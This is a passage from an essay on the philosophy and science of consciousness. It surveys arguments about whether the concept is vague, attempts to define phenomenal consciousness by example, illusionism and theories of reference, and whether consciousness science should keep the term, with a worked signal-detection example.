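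### Could consciousness have sharp edges?

Anthis's argument depends on the concept being vague. If it is sharp, every creature either is conscious or isn't, and someone who knew everything could say which. Many philosophers feel that it is sharp. They often compare consciousness to a light, which is on even when it is dim. On this view, *what* someone feels can still be vague. It may be unclear whether a sensation is a pain or a tickle, but it is an experience either way.

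Antony (2008), in *Are Our Concepts conscious state and conscious creature Vague?*, argues that the concept of consciousness is not vague. To have a vague concept such as baldness, we must be able to conceive of a series of cases that runs gradually from clear non-examples to clear examples. With baldness, we imagine men with less and less hair. Antony argues that consciousness has no counterpart to hair. Having a point of view won't do, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. Amounts of brain activity won't do either, because a link between consciousness and brains isn't part of the concept. Dualists and physicalists share the concept but disagree about that link.

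Antony (2006), in *Vagueness and the Metaphysics of Consciousness*, argues that if the concept of consciousness is sharp, and correct in being so, then the common versions of several theories are false. These include the identity theory, on which conscious states are brain states, and functionalism, on which they are states that do a certain job in the mind. Both usually equate consciousness with something complicated, and complicated physical things have fuzzy edges. A property with sharp edges can't be the same as a property with fuzzy ones. Some versions of dualism face the same problem, because they tie experience to complex physical states by laws of nature.

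The condition that the concept must be *correct* allows physicalists to reply that we conceive of consciousness as sharp but are mistaken. They must then admit that nothing has quite the property people have in mind, which is a step towards eliminativism. How big a step depends on whether sharpness is essential to the concept or an error we could correct while still talking about the same thing.

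In *Vagueness and Zombies*, the philosopher Jonathan Simon gives a different argument that the concept is sharp. He assumes that every borderline case of a word has some description that shows a competent speaker why it is borderline. For example, if Al is five feet ten inches tall, his height shows why he is a borderline case of "tall" among ordinary European men. Simon doesn't think any description of a creature's brain or behaviour could do this for "phenomenally conscious", because we can conceive of zombies, which are physical duplicates of conscious beings but have no experience. However much we learn about a fish's nervous system, we could still suppose that the fish feels nothing, so what we learn doesn't show that it is a borderline case.

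Simon argues that descriptions of experience don't give us borderline cases either. Experience could stop at an exact moment when someone falls asleep, or when a tone fades until the listener can't tell whether she still hears it, even if we don't know when that moment is. He concludes that there are no borderline cases of phenomenal consciousness, unless matter has a hidden inner nature that gives rise to experience. In that case, there might be borderline cases that we cannot yet describe.

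Simon's argument relies on zombies being conceivable, so physicalists who deny this have no reason to accept it. Even those who grant it can doubt that we could recognise every borderline case from a description available to us now. But if Simon's conclusion were true, it would be a serious problem for physicalists. As he says, the leading theories of consciousness use vague terms, so none of them could be more than roughly right.

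### What a sharp edge would cost

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness, when it's neither determinately true nor determinately false*, argues that the boundary of consciousness cannot be sharp. He says there are only four possibilities: nothing is conscious, everything is, there is a sharp line between the conscious and the unconscious, or some cases fall in between. He finds the first two hard to believe, and he thinks neither avoids the problem of the boundary. An eliminativist who gives up phenomenal consciousness will probably still want some harmless notion to distinguish being awake from being in a coma, and that notion will need a boundary too. Someone who thinks every electron is conscious must still say which collections of electrons are conscious, unless she accepts that every scattered handful is.

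The remaining options are that consciousness has a sharp boundary or that there are in-between cases. Physicalist theories nearly always base consciousness on something that comes in degrees. For instance, according to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious when the brain makes its contents widely available to the systems for memory, speech and planning. But there's no reason to expect an exact number of systems at which consciousness begins.

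A defender of sharpness could say that consciousness appears suddenly, as ice does when water gets cold enough, though even water doesn't freeze in an instant. Schwitzgebel replies that many things change together when water freezes (you can then rest a coin on it, for example). Many things don't always change together in this way when people wake up or come round from an anaesthetic, when an infant develops, or as we go from simpler animals to cleverer ones. The defender could answer that consciousness can appear suddenly while everything else changes gradually, but this would imply that consciousness makes hardly any difference to what creatures do.

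The other option is that consciousness starts with a tiny amount, which is still different from none. Schwitzgebel asks which animal would have so little. It can't be a lizard, because lizards have complex vision, and it would be odd for one to see so well but experience only a grey dot. The same goes for ants and snails. Chalmers followed similar reasoning down to thermostats.

Vagueness is a problem for dualists too. The philosopher Philip Goff argues that if vagueness is only a matter of language, the laws that connect brains with experience must be perfectly precise. A tiny change to one particle could then switch a large object's consciousness on or off. He finds this so implausible that he thinks dualists who hold this view of vagueness should accept that all large objects, including tables, are conscious.

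In *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* (2021), Michael Tye tries to reconcile the arguments for and against borderline cases of consciousness. Schwitzgebel (2021), in *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness*, reports that Tye used to believe in such cases but now finds the arguments on both sides persuasive. One argument is that consciousness must be vague if it depends on the brain, and the other is that it can't be vague if we cannot conceive of a borderline case. To reconcile them, Tye divides consciousness into two parts. One is a basic property, present even in quarks, that has no borderline cases. The other is representation, meaning that a state carries information about the world in a form ready to guide thought and action. Quarks have the basic property but are not conscious, because they represent nothing. Borderline cases of consciousness arise only because representation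 is vague.

Tye has to add a property to matter that physicists have no evidence of, which is a serious drawback, and it is unclear whether this gives him the sharp element he wants. A review of *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that it can be vague whether a state is ready to guide thought and action. It is then arbitrary which borderline states receive the basic property from their particles, and Tye had rejected rival theories for being similarly arbitrary. Schwitzgebel adds that Tye still doesn't describe a borderline case, although he had emphasized that we can't conceive of one. P. D. Magnus, commenting on Schwitzgebel's post, imagined replacing a person's electrons one by one with electrons that lack the basic property. Replacing a few surely wouldn't matter, but replacing all of them might, and there seems to be no exact number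 at which the person would stop being conscious.

### What vagueness would cost

Those who accept borderline cases of consciousness have to explain why nobody can imagine one. We can imagine that a snail feels something, or that it feels nothing, but not that it only sort of feels something. Schwitzgebel thinks this test is unfair, because when we try to imagine being the snail, we look for what its state is like, and a borderline state is not definitely like anything. He compares people who reject borderline consciousness because they can't imagine it to a schoolchild who rejects the square root of minus one because nobody can hold that many pebbles. The reviewer of Tye's book suggests that if imagining an experience from the inside means putting oneself into a similar state, then trying to imagine a borderline experience would at best produce a borderline act of imagining.

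This is a good reply to Antony and Simon. People in 1500 did not know which cases would turn out to be borderline for "alive", yet they used the word to refer to living things. We may be in the same position with consciousness. Schwitzgebel admits that he can't yet say much about what lies in the middle. If we knew that the right theory was about sharing information, we could describe brains that share slightly too little. Possible borderline cases include the anaesthetised patient, fetuses at some stage of development, land snails and some AI systems. Schwitzgebel notes in *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)* that engineers could easily build a system that makes information available to some of its parts but not others, which would leave its status unclear even to someone who accepts the workspace theory.

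David Papineau, in *Thinking about Consciousness* (2002), had already argued that "conscious" is vague, but for another reason. He thinks it isn't settled *which* property the word refers to. In humans, several properties occur together, such as a certain kind of brain activity and a certain role in guiding behaviour. In octopuses or robots, some of these may occur without the others, and our use of the word doesn't determine which one it refers to. He later explained this with an example from Block. Suppose a community has a word for whale oil, and traders bring in a petroleum product that looks and burns the same. There may be no answer to whether the old word applies to the new product, because until then nobody had needed to decide whether the word meant oil from whales or anything that does the same job.

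Among the four candidates, the program is like the whale oil, because the verdict on it changes depending on whether we care about brains or about what a thing can say. The patient is more like the man with thinning hair, because the drugs have reduced abilities that come in degrees. Schwitzgebel doubts that the word is unsettled in Papineau's way. He thinks it refers to one obvious property that our experiences share, even if that property has blurred edges. Papineau locates the vagueness in our concept, not in the octopus, which is harder to accept than it sounds. If nothing is vague about how things are for the octopus, there seems to be a definite fact about whether things are any way for it at all, and a realist will say that this is the fact she was asking about.

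For realists, vagueness also limits what people can know from their own experience. Goff holds that we learn an experience's essential nature by attending to it. Schwitzgebel remarks that this might leave no room for the borderline cases that we can't recognise, so he rejects such a strong claim about self-knowledge. A realist who follows him can still say that her headache is real, but she must give up the idea that introspection shows her everything about what makes it conscious.

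Vagueness also weakens some arguments about machines. Chalmers argued that if engineers replaced a person's brain cells one at a time with chips that did the same job, experience would survive. Otherwise it would fade away or vanish suddenly while the person went on behaving normally and reporting the same experiences, and he found both implausible. In *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, Mogensen (2025) rejects this reasoning using two assumptions he calls plausible but controversial, one of which is that consciousness has vague boundaries.

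## Can examples fix what the word means?

People learned nothing from Anthis's invented word "baltad", because its inventor pointed at a shape with no rule in mind. But people learn many ordinary words from examples, including "furniture", which hardly anyone could define. A realist can therefore hope that better examples will give "phenomenal consciousness" a clear meaning.

### Headaches and fingernails

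*Phenomenal Consciousness, Defined and Defended as Innocently as I Can Manage* (Schwitzgebel, 2016) proposes a definition by example. It replies to Frankish, who had argued that realists face two bad options. If by "consciousness" they mean something non-physical, or something people know infallibly, then it probably doesn't exist. If they mean only a tendency to make certain judgements, it exists but isn't what the argument was about.

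Schwitzgebel thinks the usual kinds of definition don't help. We can define "rectangle" by breaking the idea into parts, but the idea of phenomenal consciousness doesn't seem to have parts. We can define "heart" by what hearts do, but philosophers disagree about what, if anything, consciousness does. Synonyms such as "qualia" raise Frankish's question again.

Schwitzgebel gives examples, most of which readers can try. If you sip a drink, you notice a taste. If you press your palms against your closed eyes for several seconds, you see bright colours and shapes. He adds headaches, picturing the Eiffel Tower, running through "Happy Birthday" in your head, fear after a near miss on the road, and dreams. Other people's experiences of these kinds also count as examples.

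Then he lists things that are not phenomenally conscious, such as the growth of your fingernails and the absorption of fat in your gut. Some are mental. You knew the answer to "six times four" a minute ago, but you weren't experiencing that knowledge. The same goes for a standing plan to have lunch at 11:45, and for a picture that flashes up for a few milliseconds before something else covers it, even if it affects what you do later. In everyday thinking about the mind, phenomenal consciousness is the most obvious feature that the positive examples have and the negative ones lack.

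The definition depends heavily on the word "obvious". Other features fit the examples, such as being conscious within thirty miles of the Earth's surface, but that one isn't obvious. Schwitzgebel compares defining by example to teaching someone the word "pink" with a pink pen, cherry blossom and ham, plus some reds and pale blues for contrast. It would be odd for the learner to demand a theory of pink before agreeing that pink things exist.

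He leaves disputed cases off both lists, such as the feeling of your feet in your shoes when you aren't attending to them, or whatever a snail undergoes when someone touches its eyestalk. He wants the definition to leave us free to wonder, at least for a moment, how consciousness relates to behaviour and the brain, a requirement he calls the "wonderfulness condition". The condition allows the question to be settled later. Someone can wonder where the curve *y* = *x*² − 2*x* + 2 crosses the horizontal axis, and then notice that the expression equals (*x* − 1)² + 1, which is never zero. In the same way, we might wonder whether consciousness is physical and later find a proof that it is.

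Schwitzgebel assumes that the examples share the feature in question and that exactly one obvious category fits them. He does not assume that experiences are private, indescribable or non-physical, and he suspects that such claims are false as generalizations about experience.

The evidence from other languages and from the robot experiments casts some doubt on the first assumption, since people without philosophical training don't seem to group seeing red with feeling pain. But those participants hadn't seen Schwitzgebel's lists, and an experimenter could show people the lists and ask them to sort new cases. *A dialogue with Ordinary Person Keith* (Downes 2023) summarises a later exchange in which Frankish imagines asking an ordinary person what all his experiences have in common. The person has no answer, because seeing blue is just seeing blue and feeling pain is just feeling pain. Schwitzgebel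 replied that we can use the word for whatever the experiences have in common. The dialogue doesn't seem to be strong evidence against him, as most people would also struggle to say what chairs and lamps have in common.

### An illusionist can accept the definition

Frankish (2016), in *Not Disillusioned*, accepts the examples. Illusionists never denied that people have headaches, that they can recognise them from the inside, or that headaches and tastes share some feature. Frankish thinks the feature is having properties that dispose us to judge that these states have felt qualities. He praises Schwitzgebel for describing, in neutral terms, what every theory of consciousness has to explain. But he had asked for an idea of phenomenal consciousness that physicalists could accept and illusionists could not, and he says Schwitzgebel hasn't supplied one.

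Schwitzgebel tried to block this reply. He says he doesn't mean a disposition to judge, because he can wonder whether snails have experiences although they presumably make no judgements about them. This is a good reason to think that the words "phenomenal consciousness" don't mean such a disposition, but not that the feature itself is something else. He allows that scientists may find that all his examples share some functional property. That property could turn out to be the one Frankish describes, and then snails would lack it.

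Illusionists should question the second assumption, that the examples really share the obvious feature. Irvine and Sprevak suggest that a realist and an eliminativist can agree on the examples and on how they seem to be alike, but disagree about whether they really have the feature they seem to share. Suppose a traveller points at several roads on hot afternoons and uses a new word for the obvious thing they have that cold roads lack. The roads do have something in common, which is hot air that bends light from the sky. But the obvious thing is a pool of water, and there isn't one. Schwitzgebel admits that his definition would fail if the category were empty. He calls the assumption that it isn't empty "a substantive commitment, but not a dubious one", but an illusionist thinks it is dubious.

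### A circle of technical terms

In *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism* (2016), the philosopher Pete Mandik doubts that the two sides have a clear question to disagree about. He points out that mathematicians and physicists define their technical terms, whereas philosophers explain "phenomenal" by "qualitative", "qualitative" by "feely", and "feely" by "what it is like". Anyone who doesn't understand one of these terms will learn nothing from the rest. The words don't have their everyday meanings here either. "Feely", for example, has nothing to do with texture or temperature, because it is supposed to cover the difference between seeing blue and seeing green. And when pop stars sing about knowing what it's like to fall in love, they don't seem to be saying that love has a special kind of property.

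A realist could get out of the circle by attending to her own experience and saying "I mean *that*". Mandik answers with Ludwig Wittgenstein's example in which everyone has a box that only its owner can look into, and everyone calls the thing inside a "beetle". The boxes could all contain different things, or nothing. Illusionists are in a worse position than realists, because by their own account there are no qualia to point at. Mandik concludes that it is uninformative either to affirm or to deny that qualia exist. He calls this view qualia quietism, and when asked whether qualia exist, his answer is "No comment". He has no objection to research on consciousness in a functional sense.

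Mandik's complaint seems fair against anyone who offers only synonyms. It works less well against Schwitzgebel, because "headache" and "fingernail" are ordinary words, and because his examples include other people's experiences, so the pointing isn't wholly private. Mandik could reply that the lists are easy to follow because a functional notion sorts most of the cases the same way. For example, people can tell us about their headaches but not about the growth of their nails. The word would then have a clear meaning, though not the one realists intend.

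Frankish thinks instead that people pick up the idea of phenomenal consciousness from a mixture of activities, which he calls the "phenomenality language game". They think about how coffee smells, wonder where the colour of an after-image is, imagine someone who sees colours swapped, and hear that science has shown that colours are in us. Philosophers then add that the qualities are private and indescribable. Frankish doesn't claim that the resulting idea is fully coherent, but he thinks it has enough content for us to deny that anything matches it. That seems right, since people can deny that there are witches without an exact definition of "witch".

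Mandik also doubts that there is an illusion here. An illusion has to arise reliably in many people, as when two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads on their ends. But few people who see a patch of green think that their experience breaks the laws of nature. Frankish agrees that people need some introduction to the idea first, and compares this to probability puzzles, which mislead only people who already have some grasp of probability.

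### What pointing guarantees

The philosopher Martine Nida-Rümelin thinks that a definition by example rules out illusionism. As Frankish reports her argument, we first point to clear cases, such as suffering pain, feeling sad or seeing something blue, and then introduce a term for a feature they all share. We may use metaphors, or the phrase "what it is like", to help people notice the feature, but we can discard these later. An illusionist must then say either that the cases have no such feature in common or that nobody ever has the properties we pointed to. Both are hard to believe, since we found the properties by looking at people who seemed plainly to have them. Niikawa (2021), in *Illusionism and Definitions of Phenomenal Consciousness*, quotes her conclusion that the illusionist doesn't really deny consciousness but "is under the illusion of denying it".

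Frankish accepts that if the pointing succeeds, the term refers to something. But he thinks the shared feature is roughly that people in these states represent themselves in ways that create the illusion of an inner quality. Nida-Rümelin didn't mean that, but she can't exclude it by describing the feature more fully, because she has said that the descriptions don't count. This is a general problem for definitions by pointing. A word that relies less on description is less likely to turn out to name nothing, but we learn less when someone tells us that the thing it names exists.

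Nida-Rümelin has another argument that would exclude Frankish's reading. She holds that having an experiential property is the same thing as being aware of having it, so we can't be mistaken about having one. Frankish answers that physical states can't reveal themselves to a physical system so directly, and that our sense that they do is part of the illusion. He doesn't expect to convince her, because she is not a physicalist. This argument rests on a claim about self-knowledge rather than on how words get their meanings.

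### Phlogiston and stars

*Against Arguments from Reference* (Mallon, Machery and colleagues, 2009) describes the two main accounts philosophers of language give of how words refer to things. On the descriptive account, competent speakers associate a description with a word, and the word names whatever fits that description uniquely or best. If nothing comes close, the word names nothing. On the causal-historical account, someone introduces a word for a particular thing, others pick it up from her, and the word keeps naming that thing as long as this chain continues. Speakers can then talk about the thing even if their beliefs about it are entirely false.

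The philosopher Saul Kripke supported the second account with a story about Kurt Gödel, who proved a famous theorem about the limits of arithmetic. Suppose a man called Schmidt had proved it and Gödel had stolen the manuscript. Many people have heard nothing about Gödel except that he proved the theorem. On the descriptive account, they would be talking about Schmidt when they say "Gödel". Kripke thought it clear that they would be talking about Gödel.

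Each of these accounts favours one side of the debate about consciousness. If "phenomenal consciousness" names whatever fits a description such as "private, indescribable and non-physical", and nothing fits, then illusionists are right that there isn't any. If it names whatever we point to as examples, it very probably names something. Jesse Prinz argues that we learn words for experiences from examples, so if the examples turn out to be brain states, the words refer to brain states and realism is true. Frankish replies that we can learn a word by pointing and still attach a description to it, perhaps later, and that if the description is badly wrong, it is misleading to keep using the word.

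When a theory proves false, scientists sometimes conclude that the thing it described doesn't exist, and sometimes that they were wrong about what it was like. Chemists once believed that burning things give off phlogiston, but later discovered that they take up oxygen instead. If "phlogiston" had meant whatever makes things burn, the chemists could have said that phlogiston was oxygen and that they had been wrong about which way it moved. Instead they concluded that there was no phlogiston. Early astronomers believed that the stars were fixed in spheres that turned around the Earth each day, but when that proved false, nobody concluded that there were no stars.

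Brown and Papineau, in *Illusionism and A Posteriori Physicalism; No Fact of the Matter*, explain why such cases can go either way. Pointing alone can't fix what a word means. If someone holds up a shoe and says "that", you can't tell whether she means this shoe, shoes in general or the leather. The word also needs some description, which Schwitzgebel's negative examples provide. But if we built all our beliefs into its meaning, a single false belief would leave it naming nothing. Between these extremes, people have no reason to decide exactly which beliefs are part of the meaning until one turns out to be false. Chemists, for example, don't need to decide whether having a nucleus is part of the meaning of "atom", because all atoms have one.

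Brown and Papineau conclude that astronomers could equally well have said that there were no stars, only distant sources of light. That may overstate how free they were to choose. Astronomers could give up the celestial spheres and keep nearly everything else they believed about stars, whereas chemists who called oxygen "phlogiston" would have had to reverse most of what they had said about phlogiston. Brown and Papineau themselves accept that there would have been strong practical pressure to stop calling the women tried in Salem witches once everyone agreed that they had no magical powers.

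### Arguing from words to things

Mallon and colleagues warn against settling on a theory of reference and using it to decide whether consciousness exists. Their main example is Churchland's case against beliefs, which assumes that "belief" names whatever fits the common-sense description. William Lycan, who favoured the causal-historical account of reference, was willing to give up large parts of that description and still say that we have beliefs. The two philosophers could have agreed on all the facts about the brain and still disagreed about whether beliefs exist.

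Philosophers usually defend a theory of reference by appealing to what people would say about imaginary cases, but people don't all say the same thing. Researchers gave students in the United States and Hong Kong versions, in English, of Kripke's story in which Gödel stole the proof he is famous for. Most of the Americans said that the name referred to the man who stole the proof, as Kripke would. Most of the Hong Kong students said that it referred to the man who discovered it. But large minorities in both groups disagreed, including 45 per cent of the Americans for one story.

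One response is that words refer differently for people with different intuitions. Then "beliefs exist" could be true when one person says it and "beliefs don't exist" true when another does, just as "it is noon" can be true in New York while "it isn't noon" is true in Paris. But nobody knows which intuitions each philosopher has about all the relevant cases, so we could hardly ever tell whether two of them disagreed. Mallon and colleagues think this consequence is absurd. Another response is to choose a theory of reference for its results, but then we can't use the theory as independent support for those results.

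Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (2012) dispute this evidence in *In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*. They argue that stories like Gödel's don't decide between the two accounts, and that testing the accounts requires quite different data. Machery, Mallon and colleagues answered that most of the criticisms missed their point. The experiments were also about names of people, and words for kinds of things might work differently.

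Still, the warning seems sound even if the experiments don't hold up. Whether there is a felt quality in a headache can't depend on how English speakers use a word. Nida-Rümelin's argument is open to this objection, and so is any illusionist who argues only that nothing fits the philosophers' description. Both need an account of what happens in people who have headaches.

### Is the dispute only about a word?

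If illusionists and physicalist realists give the same account of what is going on, they may disagree only about what "conscious" means. Niikawa reaches this conclusion by going through philosophers' definitions of phenomenal consciousness. He starts from the idea that a state is phenomenally conscious if the person feels some way in virtue of being in it, and asks what happens when we add further conditions.

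| What the definition requires | Can we reasonably doubt that anything fits it? |
|---|---|
| There is some way the person feels | No |
| The person can attend to that feeling and name it | No |
| The feeling includes colours, tastes and smells | No |
| The feeling seems different from anything physical or functional | No |
| The feeling is different from anything physical or functional | Yes |
| The feeling is indescribable, private or intrinsic | Yes |
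| If people seem to feel something, they do | It depends on whether the feeling must also be non-physical |

Niikawa finds no definition of consciousness under which illusionists and realists disagree, unless that definition itself depends on a choice of terms. In his view, they disagree about whether the definition should include being non-physical. He doesn't think this makes the dispute trivial, because researchers need to agree on a meaning. Illusionists can say that philosophers introduced the term alongside thought experiments that seem to show that experience isn't physical. Realists can say that "what it is like" is the standard definition and that it doesn't require consciousness to be non-physical.

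Brown and Papineau go further and claim that neither side has the correct definition. For a long time nearly everyone assumed that conscious states were non-physical, so nobody needed to decide whether this was part of the word's meaning. Physicalists now have to decide, and nothing in earlier usage tells them how. Brown and Papineau say the same about free will. People once assumed that uncoerced decisions were outside the reach of physical law. Those who now think everything obeys physical law can say either that there is no free will or that free will obeys physical law too, without disagreeing about how anyone makes a decision. Whether to blame people for what they do remains a real question, and we can ask it without using the words "free will".

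Brown and Papineau consider a story that might show that "conscious" does require something non-physical. In it, some people have non-physical souls that give them mental lives, while others are purely physical but show all the same signs of itches and pains. We might feel that only the people with souls are conscious. Brown and Papineau answer that we have no reason to say so unless we have already adopted the illusionists' definition. This is fair, but it doesn't show that the rest of us are undecided about the meaning.

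Their diagnosis fits some physicalists well. Papineau accepts that people are strongly inclined to think consciousness is non-physical, and he thinks they are mistaken. An illusionist agrees but adds that the mistake is part of the concept, so the two seem to disagree only about the concept. Both disagree with a dualist, who thinks the world contains something they both leave out.

The diagnosis is less convincing for other physicalists. Niikawa assumes that illusionists and realists mean the same by "feels". But when Frankish agrees that there is something it is like to have a headache, he means that mechanisms representing the person's state give her information about it. Balog, also a physicalist, thinks this leaves out what matters. She believes that when we think about an experience we have, the thought shares its felt character, so we grasp that character directly. Frankish thinks introspection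 gives us only a distorted sketch of what the brain is doing. They disagree about how accurately people perceive their own minds, and they could state that disagreement without using the word "conscious".

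## Should science stop using the word?

Philosophers may never agree on what "consciousness" means, but the more practical question for scientists is whether the word helps them find things out. Psychologists have already tried doing without it.

### The behaviourists' ban

In the late nineteenth century, psychologists such as Edward Titchener trained people to observe their own experiences and describe them carefully. The method broke down over whether all thinking involves mental images. Someone working out what day it will be in ten days may or may not picture a calendar. Some psychologists argued from observers' reports that every thought could be reduced to images, and others, from similar reports, that some thoughts involved none. As Irvine and Sprevak explain, psychologists came to see the dispute as impossible to resolve because nobody could compare the two sides' evidence impartially.

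Behaviourists, beginning with John Watson in 1913, concluded that psychologists should study only what anyone could observe or control in an experiment. Skinner did not deny that inner states exist, but he and many other behaviourists avoided them for practical reasons. They thought that research on experience made no progress and that they could explain behaviour without referring to experience.

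They were wrong about inner states in general. Cognitive psychologists later found they could not explain intelligent behaviour without positing extensive unconscious processing. Conscious states took longer to return, and neuroscientists mostly avoided talking about consciousness until the 1990s. The neuroscientist Christof Koch told Scientific American that you once had to be "retired or religious or a philosopher" to do so.

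While that avoidance lasted, Patricia Churchland (1983), in *Consciousness*, suggested that the concept might come apart under pressure from evidence, as "phlogiston" and "demonic possession" had. Her main targets were the ideas that we are aware of whatever goes on in our own minds and that a single self is in control. She drew on cases like these:

- Some blind people who were good at avoiding obstacles believed that they felt changes in air pressure. When experimenters plugged their ears, they lost the ability, so they must have been listening to echoes.
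- Shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair furthest to the right. They explained their choice by its strength or colour.
- Some people who suddenly go blind through brain damage insist that they can see. They describe white curtains as red, and when they bump into furniture they complain that the room is too full.
- Surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of one patient's brain. Experimenters showed a snowy scene to the right half and a chicken's claw to the left, which controls speech. The patient's left hand, which the right half controls, chose a picture of a shovel. Asked why, he said that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed.

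These cases are strong evidence that people often don't know why they do things, or even whether they can see. They don't show that phenomenal consciousness is a bad concept, because someone can believe in felt experience without believing people always describe it correctly. Several of the cases also depend on the distinction between conscious and unconscious. For example, we can say the blind walkers used echoes unconsciously only because we take their denials as evidence of what they were conscious of.

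Churchland's more lasting suggestion was that conscious states might not form a natural kind, just as dirt and gems don't. People group diamonds with rubies because both are pretty and expensive, although a diamond is carbon and a ruby is mostly aluminium oxide. Perhaps people group conscious states together for equally superficial reasons, and the brain's processes fall into quite different categories.

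Scientists have not abandoned the concept since then. In September 2026 Bayne wrote from a conference in Santiago attended by about 500 consciousness researchers. But the concept's popularity doesn't show that Churchland was wrong about natural kinds.

### Experience that nobody can report

In most experiments on consciousness, researchers find out whether someone was conscious of a picture or a sound by asking, or by looking for some other response. This is harmless if people can always report or act on what they experience, but Block thinks they sometimes can't.

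One of Block's examples comes from experiments that George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling flashed a grid of twelve letters for a twentieth of a second. People said they had seen all the letters, but they could name only about four. If a tone just after the flash told them which row to name, they could name about three of its four letters. They didn't know in advance which row it would be, so their brains must have briefly held information about most of the grid. Block concludes that they experienced nearly all the letters in detail, though they could report only a few. A critic can say that the detail was unconscious until the tone drew attention to it, or that people experienced a grid of vague letter-like shapes.

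No one has found an experiment that clearly settles whether people have experiences they cannot report, because anything a person does to show she experienced a letter also shows that she had access to it. The neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues wrote in 2006 that this did not yet seem to be "a scientifically addressable question". Cohen and Dennett go further and reject the idea of such experiences as implausible.

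Block and the neuroscientist Victor Lamme have proposed an indirect test. Researchers would look for a marker, such as a pattern of brain activity, that is present whenever people are clearly conscious of something. If the marker also appeared when someone reported nothing, the researchers could infer that she had an experience she couldn't report. Irvine and Sprevak object that the result would fit other explanations equally well. The marker might be a sign of unconscious processing, or the person might have had a faint experience and partial access to it. In every case that researchers used to choose the marker, people had both experience and access, so nobody could tell which of the two it indicated.

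Some researchers conclude that it is safest to stop talking about phenomenal consciousness and study only access. That would give up a lot to avoid a problem that affects only some experiences, since people can report most of what they feel when someone asks. Scientists also accept claims they can't test separately when a successful theory implies them. For example, astronomers believe there are galaxies too far away for any telescope ever to detect. Block argues similarly that we should accept unreported experience if it is part of the best overall explanation of the evidence. But that requires a well-established theory of consciousness, and in *Tests for consciousness in humans and beyond*, Bayne, Seth and colleagues (2024) count at least 22 theories that researchers take seriously.

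The dispute has spread to artificial intelligence. In 2026 Anil Seth, Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that silicon-based AI is unlikely to be conscious, however intelligent it is. The neuroscientist Fleming (2026), in *Unconscious by default?*, objects that they define intelligence as "doing, or performing functions", which covers every capacity of an AI system that a cognitive scientist could measure. A measurable capacity could still be evidence of consciousness, as a cough is evidence of a cold. But researchers would need independent grounds for linking the two, and these are hard to find once they have classed every measurable capacity as something other than consciousness.

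### Irvine's case against the word

Elizabeth Irvine's *Consciousness as a Scientific Concept* (2012) argues for dropping "consciousness" from science altogether. As Irvine and Sprevak summarize the argument, researchers need a way to measure felt experience and access, and the available measures conflict even if the two always go together. The argument therefore doesn't depend on experiences that people can't report.

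Suppose that a woman takes part in 400 trials. In half of them a faint shape flashes on a screen and a pattern immediately covers it. In the other half there is only the pattern. After each trial the experimenter asks two questions. One is whether there was a shape, and she has to guess if she doesn't know. The other is what she saw, which she may answer in her own words. These are her answers:

| | Shape shown (200 trials) | No shape (200 trials) |
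|---|---|---|
| Answered "yes, there was a shape" when made to choose | 138 (69%) | 62 (31%) |
| Said in her own words that she saw something | 32 (16%) | 5 (2.5%) |

She said "I saw nothing" on 363 of the 400 trials, yet her forced choices were right on 276. Someone guessing at random would get about 200 right, and almost never as many as 276.

Psychologists measure this kind of sensitivity with a number called d′ ("d-prime"). The idea is that on each trial the woman's visual system gathers some evidence that there is a shape. The amount varies from trial to trial, because nerve cells fire irregularly, but on average there is more when a shape is present. She answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a certain cut-off. The distance between the two averages, in standard deviations (a standard measure of spread), is d′. If the amounts follow bell curves of equal width, we can calculate it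 from her answers:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The hit rate is how often she says "yes" when there is a shape, and the false-alarm rate is how often she says it when there isn't. The function z converts a proportion into standard deviations, so that z(0.5) is 0, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) is about −0.5. Her d′ is therefore about 1. A d′ of 0 would mean she couldn't tell the difference, while someone with a d′ of 3 and no bias towards either answer would be right about 93 per cent of the time. Subtracting the false alarms matters because a person who always said "yes" would have a hit rate of 100 per cent without being able to detect the shape.

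The woman was conscious of the shapes if researchers count people as conscious of whatever they can detect in a forced choice, but mostly not if they go by what she said. Forced-choice results are stable and don't depend on how cautious a person is, but they often imply that people saw things they firmly deny seeing. Critics say that the method measures only whether information got into the brain. Free reports are closer to what people mean by "conscious", but they depend heavily on how the experimenter asks. If the woman could have answered "a brief glimpse", she might have done so on some of the trials where she said "nothing".

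We can't tell from her figures which method to trust. Her free reports also give a d′ of about 1, since z(0.16) is about −1 and z(0.025) is about −2. These figures fit two accounts. She may have dimly seen the shapes on many trials and said so only when she was fairly sure, or her brain may have registered the shapes unconsciously, and she became conscious of them only when the evidence was strong.

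Researchers have the same argument about blindsight. According to Mckilliam's *Explanation, Understanding, and the Methodological Problem in Consciousness Science* (2025), the philosopher Ian Phillips thinks patients with blindsight have poor but conscious vision, which they are too cautious to report. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau disagree and continue to treat blindsight as unconscious.

Irvine thinks researchers have no acceptable way to choose between the measures of consciousness. They could declare one of them correct, but they would then be deciding what they had set out to discover.

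The conflict carries over to brain research. To find the mechanism of consciousness, researchers choose a measure and record the brain activity that occurs when people count as conscious by that measure. They tend to find early activity that may have to do with sensory processing when they use forced choice, and later activity involved in attention when they use free reports. Irvine concludes that the proposed mechanisms have no more in common than any arbitrary collection of mechanisms for perceiving and thinking.

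Irvine would therefore have scientists name what they measure. A researcher could write that the woman's sensitivity in forced choice was 1 and that she reported 16 per cent of the shapes, and could then look for the mechanism behind each result. This would leave out no data, and researchers would stop talking past one another. The researcher could still believe that the woman had experiences, because Irvine's argument is only about which concepts are useful in science.

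Irvine is clearly right that the measures conflict, but it is less clear that nothing could ever decide between them, and her remedy could make it harder to find out. If every method of measurement defines its own phenomenon, researchers have less reason to ask why the results of different methods so often correlate. If early physicists had declared that mercury and alcohol thermometers measure different quantities, they might have missed the fact that both measure temperature.

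### From touch to thermometers

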